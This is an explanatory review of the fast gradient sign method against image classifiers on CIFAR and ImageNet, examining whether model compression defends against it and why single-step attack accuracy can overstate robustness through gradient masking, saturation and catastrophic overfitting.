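# Model compression as a defence against FGSM attacks: clean and attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

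## The attack, the benchmarks and the kinds of compression

Model compression reduces the memory and computation a neural network needs, usually by storing its numbers with fewer bits or by removing some of them. Engineers compress networks to fit them on phones, cameras and other small devices. Some researchers have also proposed compression as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. Many experiments test this defence with a single attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and count how many attacked images a compressed classifier still labels correctly. The significance of that count depends on how FGSM works and how it compares with stronger attacks.

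### Adversarial examples and FGSM

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each correctly classified image, they searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded for every image on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example in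 much the same way, as a natural-looking input, very close to a real one, that receives a different and incorrect label.

The 2013 search was slow, because it solved a new optimisation problem for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, FGSM:

x′ = clip(x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)))

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label and L is the loss, a number that rises as the network's output moves away from y. The gradient ∇L(x, y) has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so FGSM moves every pixel value by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the attacker may make. The clip function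 then sets any value outside the valid range (0 to 255 for an 8-bit image) to the nearest limit, a step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats as part of the method in practice. The attack needs one backward pass through the network, which is why *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recommends it for tasks that need many altered images.

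The FGSM formula comes from treating the loss as linear for a small change δ: L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ, where g is the gradient. The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible while no δᵢ exceeds ε in size. This limits the maximum norm of δ, also written ℓ∞, which is the largest absolute value among its entries. Each term of the sum involves only its own pixel value, so the attacker can maximise each term separately by choosing δᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ), for a total gain of ε·Σ|gᵢ|. Clipping only shortens the interval within which each value can move, so the argument still holds. FGSM is therefore the best possible attack on the linearised loss. How well it works on the true loss depends on how accurate the linear approximation is over the whole distance ε.

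A linear classifier shows how small changes add up. It computes a score Σ wᵢxᵢ and picks one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The strongest attack that changes each input by at most ε shifts the score by ε·Σ|wᵢ|, which is ε·m·n for n inputs with mean absolute weight m. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is (8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96, which is enough to change the class of an image with a score of 0.9, although no pixel value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.01 and the attacker chose the signs of the changes at random, the typical shift would be only about 0.017, because most of the changes would cancel.

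Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same arithmetic explains adversarial examples in deep networks, because their usual building blocks behave almost linearly. FGSM is exact for logistic regression. Their logistic model for telling MNIST 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of FGSM images at a maximum-norm budget of 0.25. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network (one built from piecewise linear units) misclassified 87.15% of FGSM images at ε = 0.1, an accuracy of 12.85%. That ε applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it is not a tenth of the brightness range.

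Other experiments limit the Euclidean length of the change, its ℓ2 norm √(Σδᵢ²). Under that limit the best change to a linearised loss points straight along the gradient:

x′ = clip(x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂)

The gain before clipping is ε·‖g‖₂. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this version as "Fast Gradient L₂", and *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports results for compressed networks under an ℓ2 version of FGSM. This version changes pixels with larger gradient entries more, whereas the maximum-norm attack changes all pixels equally. The budgets for the two attacks are not interchangeable. An FGSM change of 8/255 to a CIFAR image has an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, while ℓ2 tests on the same images commonly allow 0.5.

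### Measuring accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a named attack at a stated budget, and is called "FGSM accuracy" when the attack is FGSM. Worst-case accuracy is the share it would classify correctly if every image received the most harmful change the budget allows.

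Defenders care about worst-case accuracy, but in general researchers cannot compute it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. An attack that finds a harmful change proves that the image is vulnerable, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Attacked accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound.

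Projected gradient descent (PGD) gives a tighter upper bound than FGSM on a model's accuracy under the worst possible attack. It repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, and after each step it resets any pixel that has changed by more than ε to the nearest allowed value. Since it recomputes the gradient each time, it can follow a loss that curves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better.

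Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD can fail when the step size is poor or when the usual cross-entropy loss yields gradients of almost zero. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to get misclassified. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and got a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers, the drop was more than 10%.

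AutoAttack is now the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers set up by Croce and colleagues. They do not accept classifiers whose gradients with respect to the input are zero. Gradient attacks fail on these classifiers even when there are changes to the input that would fool them, a problem known as gradient masking. The exclusion matters for any defence that works by rounding, such as coarse rounding of the input, because rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

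An attack's success also depends on which network supplies the gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the change from the gradients of the network under test. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes it on one network and applies it to another, such as a compressed copy. Szegedy and colleagues found that only some of their altered images also caused errors in other networks. Changes computed on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused errors on 20.3% of images in a network with layers of 100 units. Changes computed on the smaller network caused errors on 6.6% of images in the larger one.

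The main defence that has lasted is adversarial training, which means training on attacked images as well as, or instead of, clean ones. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, the error rate of a maxout network under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD images and wrote the goal as a min–max problem over the network's parameters θ:

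min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Their CIFAR-10 results show how much the same network's attacked accuracy depends on the choice of attack. They used 7-step PGD to train the network, a widened version of ResNet, which is a common convolutional architecture. All the attacks in the table have a maximum-norm budget of 8/255.

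| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network under test | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network under test | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network under test | 45.8% |
| FGSM | A separately trained copy | 67.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | A copy trained only on clean images | 85.6% |
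| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

RobustBench lists a network from the same work with 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. FGSM accuracy therefore overstated worst-case accuracy by at least about 12 percentage points, even though nobody had designed the network to confuse the attack. Someone who tested only with attack images made on the ordinarily trained copy would have concluded that the attack hardly worked.

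Without adversarial training, a network usually has no robustness for FGSM to overstate. On the leaderboard, an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 (a wide ResNet with 28 layers) has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The top entry, an adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under the same attack. So when a study compresses an ordinarily trained network and reports high FGSM accuracy at 8/255, either compression has made the network robust, or FGSM has missed harmful changes that a stronger attack would find.

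### CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Most of the measurements come from three image datasets. The budgets below are the maximum-norm budgets that Croce and colleagues fixed for RobustBench.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Test images | Chance accuracy | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 10,000 | 10% | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | varies, often cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 0.1% | 4/255 |

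Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 small colour images, 50,000 of them for training, with exactly 1,000 test images per class. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images, but each has a fine and a coarse label, and the usual task is to predict the fine one. For ImageNet, researchers normally report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. Papers differ in how they state ε, so a bare "ε = 8" may need converting before it can be compared with values from other papers.

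Attacked accuracy can fall below chance accuracy, which is what random guessing would achieve, because an attacker can deliberately steer an image towards a wrong class. This is how an ordinary network gets 0.0% on a task with ten classes.

ImageNet's smaller budget does not make it easier to defend, because a 224 × 224 crop has 150,528 pixel values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image. In the linear example, with the same mean weight and half the budget, the shift would be about 24 times larger. Real networks with more inputs tend to have smaller weights per input, so this comparison overstates the difference. It still shows why a change too small to notice can alter the label.

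Some researchers doubt that these budgets are realistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so strongly that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, and that results on CIFAR-10 do not carry over to higher resolutions. This is a good reason not to treat attacked accuracy as a forecast of real-world security, but it is a weaker objection to comparing a compressed network with its original when both face the same attack at the same budget.

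### The kinds of compression

Quantization stores a network's weights, or its intermediate values (activations), with fewer bits. Networks usually train with 32-bit numbers. An 8-bit version allows only 256 values, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest one, and the weight takes up a quarter of the space. Engineers can apply the rounding after training (post-training quantization) or simulate it during training so that the weights adapt to it (quantization-aware training).

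Pruning removes weights, most simply by setting those closest to zero to exactly zero. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights, from structured pruning, which removes whole filters or channels. Unstructured pruning can remove more weights, but the remaining ones are scattered through memory, so ordinary hardware gains little speed. The compression rate is the share of the original parameters removed by pruning or another method, so a rate of 90% leaves a tenth of them. Some papers instead report compression as a factor, which may include savings from methods other than pruning. The same paper cites 35× compression of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, using a combination of pruning, quantization with shared weights and Huffman coding.

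Low-rank factorization replaces a large weight matrix with a product of two thin ones. For example, a 512 × 512 matrix holds 262,144 weights. If the product of a 512 × 32 matrix and a 32 × 512 matrix approximates it well enough, those two matrices can replace it with 32,768 weights in total, a compression rate of 87.5%. The rank, here 32, limits the number of independent input directions the layer can respond to.

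Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and it trains on the teacher's probabilities for all the classes rather than on the correct label alone. Defensive distillation, introduced in 2015, uses the same procedure, but the student is the same size as the teacher, so it does not compress the model. Carlini and Wagner reported in 2016 that it was not robust.

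These four methods all change the network, whereas another line of work compresses the input images, in the hope that a lossy format such as JPEG will discard the attacker's changes. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) recount in *Keep It Real* that early work called JPEG a very effective defence, until other researchers wrote a differentiable version of JPEG and bypassed it completely. Räber and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet images and a maximum-norm budget of 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 5.19% with JPEG and 39.00% with MRIC, a learned image codec, in the setting that produces the most realistic reconstructions. However, they tried fewer kinds of attack on MRIC. Because the classifier itself was unchanged, these results are not evidence about quantized or pruned networks.

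### Why compression might help or hurt

Quantization might defend against FGSM because rounding activations can erase small perturbations, but rounding can also enlarge them. If a network rounds activations to the nearest tenth, 0.52 and 0.54 both become 0.5, so a shift from one to the other disappears. But 0.54 and 0.56 become 0.5 and 0.6, so a shift of 0.02 grows to 0.1. When activations are spread evenly between the levels, the two effects cancel exactly on average, because a shift of 0.02 crosses a boundary one time in five and then becomes 0.1. The average matters because an FGSM perturbation works by adding up thousands of small shifts. Rounding should therefore erase an attack only where activations tend to lie well away from the boundaries between levels. Rounding the weights while leaving the activations at full precision does not erase input noise at all.

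Pruning may weaken the attack because it removes terms from the shift, ε·Σ|wᵢ|. Removing half the weights in the CIFAR example reduces the shift from 0.96 to 0.48. But the score on the clean image also loses half its terms, which can reduce the margin, the distance between the score and the point where the label changes. The attack changes the label only if the shift exceeds the margin. An image with a margin of 1.2 is safe before pruning. After pruning, it is still safe if its margin falls to 0.6, but not if it falls to 0.4. If the model is retrained after pruning, the remaining weights may grow to make up for the missing ones, which would increase the shift again.

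Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to expect compression to make networks less resistant to attack. A boundary that keeps every permitted version of an image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the clean images, so representing it should take a larger network. In their experiments, small networks trained on PGD images predicted a single class for every image, although the same networks could learn the task from clean images. Larger networks also resisted one-step attacks better after ordinary training. These results may not fully apply to pruned networks, which inherit their weights from a larger network, because the small networks in the experiments were trained from scratch.

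Compression may also make very little difference either way. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested EEGNet, a small network that classifies brain recordings, on the BCI Competition IV-2a dataset. They compared the original network with a version that had half its weights removed and with two 8-bit versions. Under PGD at a budget of 0.005, all four had an accuracy between 22% and 24%. Brain recordings are not photographs, but the attack did have usable gradients, because Rehman and Shafique simulated the 8-bit arithmetic in a differentiable form.

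## Why accuracy under a single-step attack can overstate robustness

FGSM accuracy is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so low figures are more informative than high ones. An FGSM accuracy of 5% proves that worst-case accuracy is at most 5%, while an FGSM accuracy of 60% shows only that it is somewhere between 0% and 60%. For the same reason, if compression raises FGSM accuracy from 40% to 60%, worst-case accuracy may have risen, fallen or stayed at zero.

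Even in an undefended network, FGSM accuracy can be far higher than worst-case accuracy. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 43.0% under FGSM and 0.0% under 25-step PGD. For an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28, the figures were 28.0% and 0.0%. Gomes's accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 test images and a sampling error of up to 7 points either way, far too small to explain the gap. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, reported similar results for an ordinary Wide ResNet at the same budget, with 39% accuracy under FGSM and 1% under PGD. Compression studies often start from networks like these, so a double-digit FGSM accuracy may not be a result of compression.

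When the loss is curved, the network's outputs saturate, a layer has no useful derivative, or the network was trained on FGSM images, FGSM can miss small changes to an image that would cause misclassification.

### A loss that curves

FGSM measures the slope of the loss at the clean image and then moves the full distance ε. If the slope changes sign on the way, the attack overshoots. Suppose that moving one input value by x changes the loss by x − 10x², and that ε is 0.2. The slope is 1 − 20x, which equals 1 at the clean image, so FGSM sets x = 0.2. The loss changes by 0.2 − 10 × 0.04 = −0.2, so the attack makes the model more confident in the correct label.

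PGD with steps of 0.01 recomputes the slope at each step and climbs until the slope reaches zero at x = 0.05. There the loss has risen by 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.025, the largest rise within the budget. If a rise of 0.02 is enough to change the label, the image is vulnerable even though it counts as robust under FGSM.

In this example, a smaller budget would have made FGSM stronger. Any ε below 0.1 raises the loss, and ε = 0.05 maximises it. The same thing happens in real networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet, with a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class the network considers least likely. They also used an iterative version with steps of one brightness level. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network and of one trained partly on one-step attack images.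 Both had a clean accuracy of about 78%.

| Maximum-norm budget | Ordinary training, one step | Ordinary training, iterative | One-step adversarial training, one step | One-step adversarial training, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 73.5% | 29.1% |
| 4/255 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 74.0% | 7.5% |
| 8/255 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 74.5% | 3.0% |
| 16/255 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 73.9% | 1.5% |

Worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the perturbation budget, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change. Yet the ordinary network was more accurate under the one-step attack at 16/255 than at 4/255. The iterative attack removed almost all of that accuracy.

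In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) proposed a partial remedy that adds little computation. The attack takes a small random step before computing the gradient, then uses the rest of the perturbation budget for the gradient step. The random step often moves the starting point out of a sharply curved region around the clean image. In the example above, a random step of 0.1 in either direction followed by a gradient step of 0.1 returns to zero, so the attack no longer helps the defender, but it still misses the peak. On Lin and colleagues' ordinary Wide ResNet, adding the random step lowered accuracy from 29% to 17% at 16/255 and from 39% to 37% at 8/255. At 2/255 it raised accuracy from 59% to 72%, presumably because a random step wastes part of the budget where the loss is already close to linear.

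### Saturated outputs and defensive distillation

A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. For defensive distillation, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a first network at a high T and recorded its probabilities for every training image (*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*). They then trained a second network of the same size, at the same T, to reproduce those probabilities, and ran it at T = 1 to classify new images.

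Defensive distillation appeared to be an excellent defence. It cut the success rate of an attack that changes a limited number of pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and took this to mean that the network had become less sensitive to its input. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then tested FGSM on MNIST with a maximum-norm budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded against 88.03% of images on an ordinary nine-layer network and against fewer than 1.5% on a network distilled at T = 100.

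A simpler explanation for the tiny gradients is that the scores are divided by T during training but not afterwards. Suppose there are two classes, and the training labels call for a gap of 1.5 between the divided scores, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.18. At T = 100, the network has to produce a raw gap of 150 to match the labels. When T is then set to 1, the wrong class gets a probability of about e⁻¹⁵⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero.

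At temperature T = 1, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each score is pᵢ − 1 for the correct class and pᵢ for the others. If the probabilities are exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, these derivatives are all zero, and so is the gradient at the pixels. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged. Dividing all the scores by 100 doesn't change which score is largest, so the network assigns the same labels to the same images at T = 100 and T = 1. Switching from T = 100 to T = 1 therefore adds no robustness, even though it can raise FGSM accuracy to the level of clean accuracy.

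Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, confirmed that the scores had grown. The absolute values of an image's scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary MNIST network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100. They divided the scores by T again before computing gradients and made two smaller changes to the original pixel attack. Against the distilled network, the modified attack produced the label they wanted on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack, which they had tuned for the distilled network, succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary one.

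Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), replaced the loss. The new attacks use the difference between raw scores, which does not saturate, and search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. They succeeded on every image tested, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. For a randomly chosen wrong label on CIFAR-10, the average maximum-norm change was 0.023 (about 5.9/255) for the distilled network and 0.013 (about 3.3/255) for the ordinary one. Distillation meant the attacks needed a slightly larger change, but the average was still inside the usual budget of 8/255. Across temperatures from 1 to 100 on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found almost no correlation between the temperature and the size of change needed.

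They also found that dividing the scores by T restored the gradients, but FGSM still failed against the distilled network, and they could not explain why. Underflow is therefore enough to make FGSM fail here, but it is evidently not the only cause, so a tester who repairs the gradients should still run an iterative attack. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a revised version.

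The arithmetic does not depend on the student being the same size as the teacher. A smaller student that trains only on high-temperature probabilities and then runs at T = 1 will also have inflated scores, so its FGSM accuracy needs the same scrutiny.

### Rounding, randomness and layers without a useful derivative

Rounding produces zero gradients more directly. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive layers, so one rounding layer makes the whole product zero.

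The straight-through estimator gets round this by using the rounded value on the forward pass and a derivative of 1 on the backward pass. Lin and colleagues write it as

y = x + stop_gradient(Quantize(x) − x)

where stop_gradient tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant. The two x terms cancel in the value, which leaves Quantize(x), but only the first x contributes to the derivative. Researchers introduced the estimator for training, because a network with rounding layers cannot otherwise learn through them.

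An attacker can use the straight-through derivative in the same way. Suppose the loss is three times an input rounded to the nearest tenth, and the input is 0.54. The rounded value is 0.5, the loss is 1.5 and the true derivative is zero, so plain FGSM leaves the input unchanged. The straight-through derivative, which ignores the rounding, is 3. Using it with a budget of 0.03, FGSM moves the input to 0.57, which rounds to 0.6, and the loss rises to 1.8. If the input were instead 0.52 and the budget 0.01, FGSM would move it to 0.53, which still rounds to 0.5, and the loss would not change. In that case the rounding has absorbed the attack. Plain FGSM fails in both cases, so its failure does not show whether the rounding absorbed the attack or only hid the gradient.

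Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, generalised the trick as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real network forwards, but on the backward pass replaces each troublesome layer with a smooth function that behaves similarly. The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute there too, the attack was much weaker or failed completely. The substituted gradients are slightly wrong at each step, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack, and a single FGSM step with BPDA may still miss many adversarial examples.

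Their test of thermometer encoding is closely relevant to quantization. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer, so that with ten levels a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a maximum-norm budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), under an iterative attack that they had built for the encoding. BPDA reduced the accuracy of a Wide ResNet with the same defence to 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full budget. With adversarial training added, accuracy was 80% under the designers' attack and 30% under BPDA. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so the encoding apparently reduced robustness, probably because the network had trained against too weak an attack.

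A single gradient can also be unreliable when a network behaves randomly, because the gradient from one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of the network's activations on each run, with probabilities that depend on their size. Its designers tested it only with single gradient steps. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step of an iterative attack, and also fixed a numerical fault that made gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a maximum-norm budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Lin and colleagues raise the same objection to early claims about binarized networks, which used randomized rounding.

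Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference, all claiming white-box robustness, and found obfuscated gradients in seven. They broke six completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits the designers had chosen. Most of those designers had tested with iterative attacks, so replacing FGSM with ordinary PGD does not show that a defence is robust when its gradients are useless to an attacker.

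### Training on FGSM images

A network can also develop masked gradients during training, without any unusual layers. Adversarial training with FGSM trains a network to have a low loss on FGSM images. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a flexible network can achieve this either by becoming robust, so that no allowed change raises the loss much, or by developing a loss so curved around the training images that FGSM produces weak attacks.

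They found the second outcome in the adversarially trained Inception v3 from Kurakin and colleagues. A one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine between the directions of the two attacks, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss had not gone flat, but the gradient pointed in a direction that was unhelpful to the one-step attack.

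The last two columns of the ImageNet table above show that, at 4/255, one-step adversarial training raised accuracy from 27.2% to 74.0% under the one-step attack, but only from 5.5% to 7.5% under the iterative attack.

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with standard FGSM, they found that accuracy was much higher on attacked images than on clean ones. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so worst-case accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and this result shows that the attack has failed. They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, and the change is so simple and predictable that a network can learn to recognise it and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used an attack that did not need the correct label, or an iterative attack. They advised against testing with any one-step attack that uses the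 correct label, and suggested using the network's predicted label instead.

That advice may not go far enough. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use correct labels. It suggests curvature as a possible cause, because at small budgets a step along the gradient's sign lowered the loss, as in the example with x − 10x². Using the predicted label also makes no difference to FGSM when the network classifies the clean image correctly, because the predicted and correct labels are then the same. On those images, an iterative attack can expose harmful changes that FGSM missed, but switching labels cannot.

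FGSM training can appear to work for many passes over the data (epochs) and then fail abruptly. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). When it happens, accuracy under PGD drops to 0%, even on the training images. Starting FGSM from the clean image, taking too large a step, and using certain learning-rate schedules or numbers of epochs all make it more likely. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracks one such run with a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 13, accuracy under 10-step PGD collapsed while FGSM accuracy jumped, on both training and test images. Someone measuring only FGSM accuracy would have mistaken the failure for a large improvement.

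Gomes reports results for two networks trained on FGSM images at 8/255, one of which suffered catastrophic overfitting. The overfitted network had 73.0% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under AutoAttack at the same budget, while the other network had 33.5% and 26.0%. The overfitted network also had higher clean accuracy, at 78.0% against 67.0%, so it would look better on both clean and attacked accuracy in a study that used only FGSM.

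Lin and colleagues report an even more extreme case in an appendix. They trained a Wide ResNet on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 and tested it with FGSM at 8/255. Its accuracy was 94.18% when the attack used the network's own gradients, almost equal to its clean accuracy of 94.55%, but 51.65% when the attack was computed on VGG-16, a separately trained network of a different design. The transfer figure may be a misprint, because 51.65% also appears in the same table as the white-box accuracy of a network trained on FGSM with a random start. It is probably correct there, since the main results give 52% for that network. Even if the transfer figure is wrong, the direction of the result probably stands, because Lin and colleagues also write that the FGSM-trained network was much worse under transfer than the random-start network, which scored 87.39%.

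*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) also attributes catastrophic overfitting to gradient masking. Wong, Rice and Kolter got FGSM training to work with a random start, and suggested checking PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping when it falls. Later methods add stronger noise before the FGSM step, or penalise differences between the gradients at clean and attacked images. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews these remedies and concludes that they still do not adequately explain the mechanism. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training among its baselines as a method known to suffer from catastrophic overfitting.

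### Checks for gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs. Each describes a result that a well-functioning white-box attack should not produce.

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. The iterative attack has the same budget and more information, so it has probably got stuck.
- Transferred attacks, or others that do not use the network's gradients, do more damage than white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues saw this with the adversarially trained Inception v3 at 16/256, where accuracy was 73.4% under its own one-step attack and 63.7% when the attack came from Inception v4. Lin and colleagues saw it in a tanh-quantized network.
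- An attack with no limit on the change fails to reach 0% accuracy. With no limit, an attacker could turn every image into the same grey square. Gomes found 4.0% accuracy under unlimited PGD for a published defence called Adversarial Interpolation.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds harmful changes on images where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger budget does not increase the attack's success. In Gomes's tests, a network that trained on FGSM images at 16/255 had 77.0% FGSM accuracy at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255. AutoAttack reduced it to 0.0% at 8/255.

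A quicker test for saturation and rounding is to count the images whose gradient is exactly zero. FGSM leaves those images unchanged, so the model's accuracy on them is the same with or without the attack.

A badly configured attack may also produce a warning sign on an ordinary network. Lin and colleagues' random-start network had 81% accuracy under FGSM and 84% under PGD at 2/255. Their rule for choosing the number of iterations gives PGD only two steps at that budget, which is a likelier explanation for the higher accuracy under PGD than masking. Passing all five checks also proves little, since Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case.

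They also recommend combining attacks image by image. If two attacks each leave 50% accuracy but succeed on different halves of the test set, every image is misclassified under one of them, so accuracy against the combined attack is 0%. Reporting the lower of the two averages would overstate it as 50%.

### When FGSM accuracy is informative

Gomes compared FGSM with AutoAttack on 25 CIFAR-10 networks and found that the two accuracies rise and fall together, except in networks that mask their gradients. FGSM accuracy at 8/255 exceeded AutoAttack accuracy by 6 to 12.5 points in the 16 defended networks without signs of masking, and by 32.5 to 77 points in the six he identified as masking.

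| Network (CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 8/255) | FGSM accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained at 8/255 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| *Fast is better than free* (FGSM with random start) | 55.0% | 42.5% |
| FGSM-trained at 8/255, overfitted | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training with gradient clipping | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Feature Scatter, a published defence | 71.5% | 39.0% |

He also proposed a measure of masking that takes little computation, the average cosine similarity between the changes that FGSM and a 10-step PGD attack make to the same image. At 8/255 it was between 0.58 and 0.79 for the sound defended networks and below 0.49 for the masking ones. The values depend on the architecture, so a tester needs a sound network of the same design for comparison.

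Neither the correlation nor the cosine measure works well on undefended networks, which is a problem for compression research. The ordinary ResNet-18 had a 43-point gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy and a cosine similarity of 0.06, about the same as the overfitted network. Gomes did not classify it as masking, and its loss may just be very curved. Even so, small changes in curvature could raise or lower the FGSM accuracy of a compressed copy of such a network by many points while its worst-case accuracy stayed at zero.

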